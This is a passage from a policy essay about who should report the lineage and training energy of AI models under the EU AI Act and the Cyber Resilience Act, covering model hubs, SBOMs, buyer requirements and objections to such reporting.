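| Developer of A, with a free and open licence | No SBOM if it earns nothing from A, though it may have a steward's lighter duties | Copyright policy and public summary of training data, but no energy figure |
| Developer of A, with a restrictive licence | SBOM if it supplies A commercially | The same two duties, plus an energy figure for regulators and documentation for companies that use A |
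| Makers of B, C, D and E | Nothing | Nothing |
| Model hub | Nothing for hosting alone | Nothing for hosting alone |
| Company that sells the program | SBOM with at least the top-level components | No energy figure for E |

If A's licence is free and open, nobody has to record the energy used to make any of the five models. If the licence is restrictive, regulators can obtain the energy figure for A, but the makers of B to E can't demand it.

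Neither law produces a record of descent for E. The program's SBOM should list E as a component, but it needn't mention D, because E runs without D. The seller could add D voluntarily, using the ancestry fields in CycloneDX or SPDX.

### Who is best placed to report?

A model's uploader knows the most about how it was made, including which models it was derived from and how many hours it was trained. But no regulator could check hundreds of thousands of derivatives. Requiring developers of large base models to report would be easier to enforce and would cover most of the known training footprint.

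The AI Act already has such a duty, but it exempts many of the open models that other people build on. The Commission can amend the Act's lists of required information in response to technological developments, so it might be able to add energy use to the information providers must give other companies. It can also set a standard method for measuring energy use. Ending the open-source exemption would take new legislation, because the exemption is in the Act itself.

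A model hub can apply one rule to every upload, and it already stores the links between models. It can't observe training that takes place elsewhere, so it would have to rely on uploaders or their software for the energy figures. EU law doesn't currently require hubs to report this information. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, hosting software doesn't in itself count as supplying it, and under the Commission's guidelines for the AI Act, the developer who uploads a model is its provider.

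The company that deploys a model is easier to regulate than a hobbyist and can measure the energy used to run it, but it has less influence over how the model was documented. Commercial suppliers often ignore their customers' need for SBOMs, and an unpaid volunteer has even less reason to answer a questionnaire.

Public buyers could act without a new law. The Cyber Resilience Act lets any buyer set stricter requirements for its own purchases, and US agencies can still ask for SBOMs. A public hospital could require suppliers to name the models in their software, list each model's known ancestors and state which figures are missing. Such requirements would affect only companies that want the contract, and a new government can quickly reverse them; OMB, for example, ended its requirement with a four-paragraph memo.

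Private buyers already make similar demands, though survey estimates of how often vary widely. In Sonatype's survey, 60 percent of companies required the businesses they worked with to maintain an SBOM. In ENISA's survey, 10 percent had mandatory SBOM terms in their supplier contracts. A supplier can maintain an SBOM without handing it over, which may explain part of the difference.

The duties could reasonably be split, with developers of large base models reporting training energy, hubs collecting the links between models, and companies that run models reporting the energy used after release. Hobbyists would then need to supply only the parent model's name and, if their software recorded it, the energy they used to modify it.

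### What could a hub do by itself?

A hub could ask every uploader where the model came from and offer three answers: a named parent, "trained from scratch" and "don't know". An empty `base_model` field can currently mean any of these, so the question could remove much of the doubt. For models already on the site, the hub could compare weights and suggest a likely parent for the uploader to confirm.

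Training software could fill in most of the other answers, as AutoTrain already does for emissions. A hub could give other fine-tuning and merging programs a standard way to send the parent model's exact version, the type of derivative and the energy used, which the uploader would only need to confirm.

Gaps should be visible on the model's page. If A's developer had reported no energy figure, E's page might read:

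```
Base model             user-three/model-d, version 5d20...
Energy, own step       1 kWh (estimated)
Energy, ancestors      at least 502 kWh (no figure for model A)
```

The words "at least" matter because the true figure for the ancestors is 1,000,502 kWh. Without the note about A, a reader would underestimate the energy E took by a factor of about 2,000.

In ENISA's survey, nearly two thirds of organisations said they needed SBOMs with declared gaps. That figure includes both those that wanted only direct dependencies and those that wanted the full list.

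Nobody seems to have tested these changes on a model hub. A hub could ask half of new uploaders the question about parent models, compare their answers with the model cards from the other half, and check a sample by hand. This would take little effort and would show whether people answer truthfully or just click "don't know".

### Objections

Small developers may struggle with even modest duties. ENISA's *SME CRA Survey Report* (2026) covers smaller companies' readiness for the Cyber Resilience Act, based on responses from 194 organisations in 31 countries. An independent guide to the law, cyberresilienceact.eu (2026), summarises the result as widespread awareness but little readiness. OpenSSF's *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness Report* (2026), which had 843 respondents, found that awareness had stopped growing.

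ENISA's SBOM survey seems to contradict this, because about a quarter of companies with fewer than 50 employees had mature SBOM systems, compared with 6 percent of large ones. But only about 53 of the respondents were that small, and many of the smallest sold SBOM tools or services, so the survey is weak evidence about volunteers who quantize models in their spare time. It would be better to exempt hobbyists from legal duties, as the EU does, and let software fill in their cards.

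Companies also worry about trade secrets. Both EU laws address this by keeping records confidential. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, national authorities can pool information from SBOMs to study Europe's dependence on particular components, but only after making it anonymous. Anonymous data is enough to count how many products use a package, but it wouldn't work for lineage, because a reader can't trace E to A if their names are removed.

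The argument for secrecy is fairly weak for open models. Their weights are already public, and outsiders can often estimate how much computing was used in training, so an energy total reveals little more. Naming teacher models is legally riskier, so a hub might start by requiring developers to name only the parent models whose weights they reused.

Box-ticking is a more serious problem. In ENISA's survey, 28 percent of organisations, and 36 percent of large ones, saw software SBOMs mainly as a mandatory burden. OWASP's completeness score for AI models also encourages box-ticking, because it rewards nearly empty records. A short list of facts that people use, with occasional checks on popular base models, would probably do more good than 50 fields that uploaders fill with placeholders.

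Uploaders might also move to another hub if Hugging Face asked too many questions or rejected models with incomplete cards, although they would be leaving a site with far more models and users than its rivals. No study seems to have measured this risk. A "don't know" option would give uploaders less reason to leave.

Moving out of the EU is less useful for avoiding the AI Act, because the law also applies to providers elsewhere if they release their models in the EU. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from a model's release, a company that builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU becomes the model's provider instead.

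A public list of components could help attackers choose targets, which is one reason some companies want to keep SBOMs private. But attackers can often find vulnerable systems without one. During Log4Shell, they could send the same malicious text to thousands of servers and see which responded. The concern is stronger for models, because attacks on a base model can also work on its descendants. Yet an attacker can often identify an open model's parent by comparing weights, while a hospital that uses the model may not have the skills to do so. Publishing the parent's name would therefore probably help the hospital more than the attacker. Energy figures would be almost useless to an attacker.
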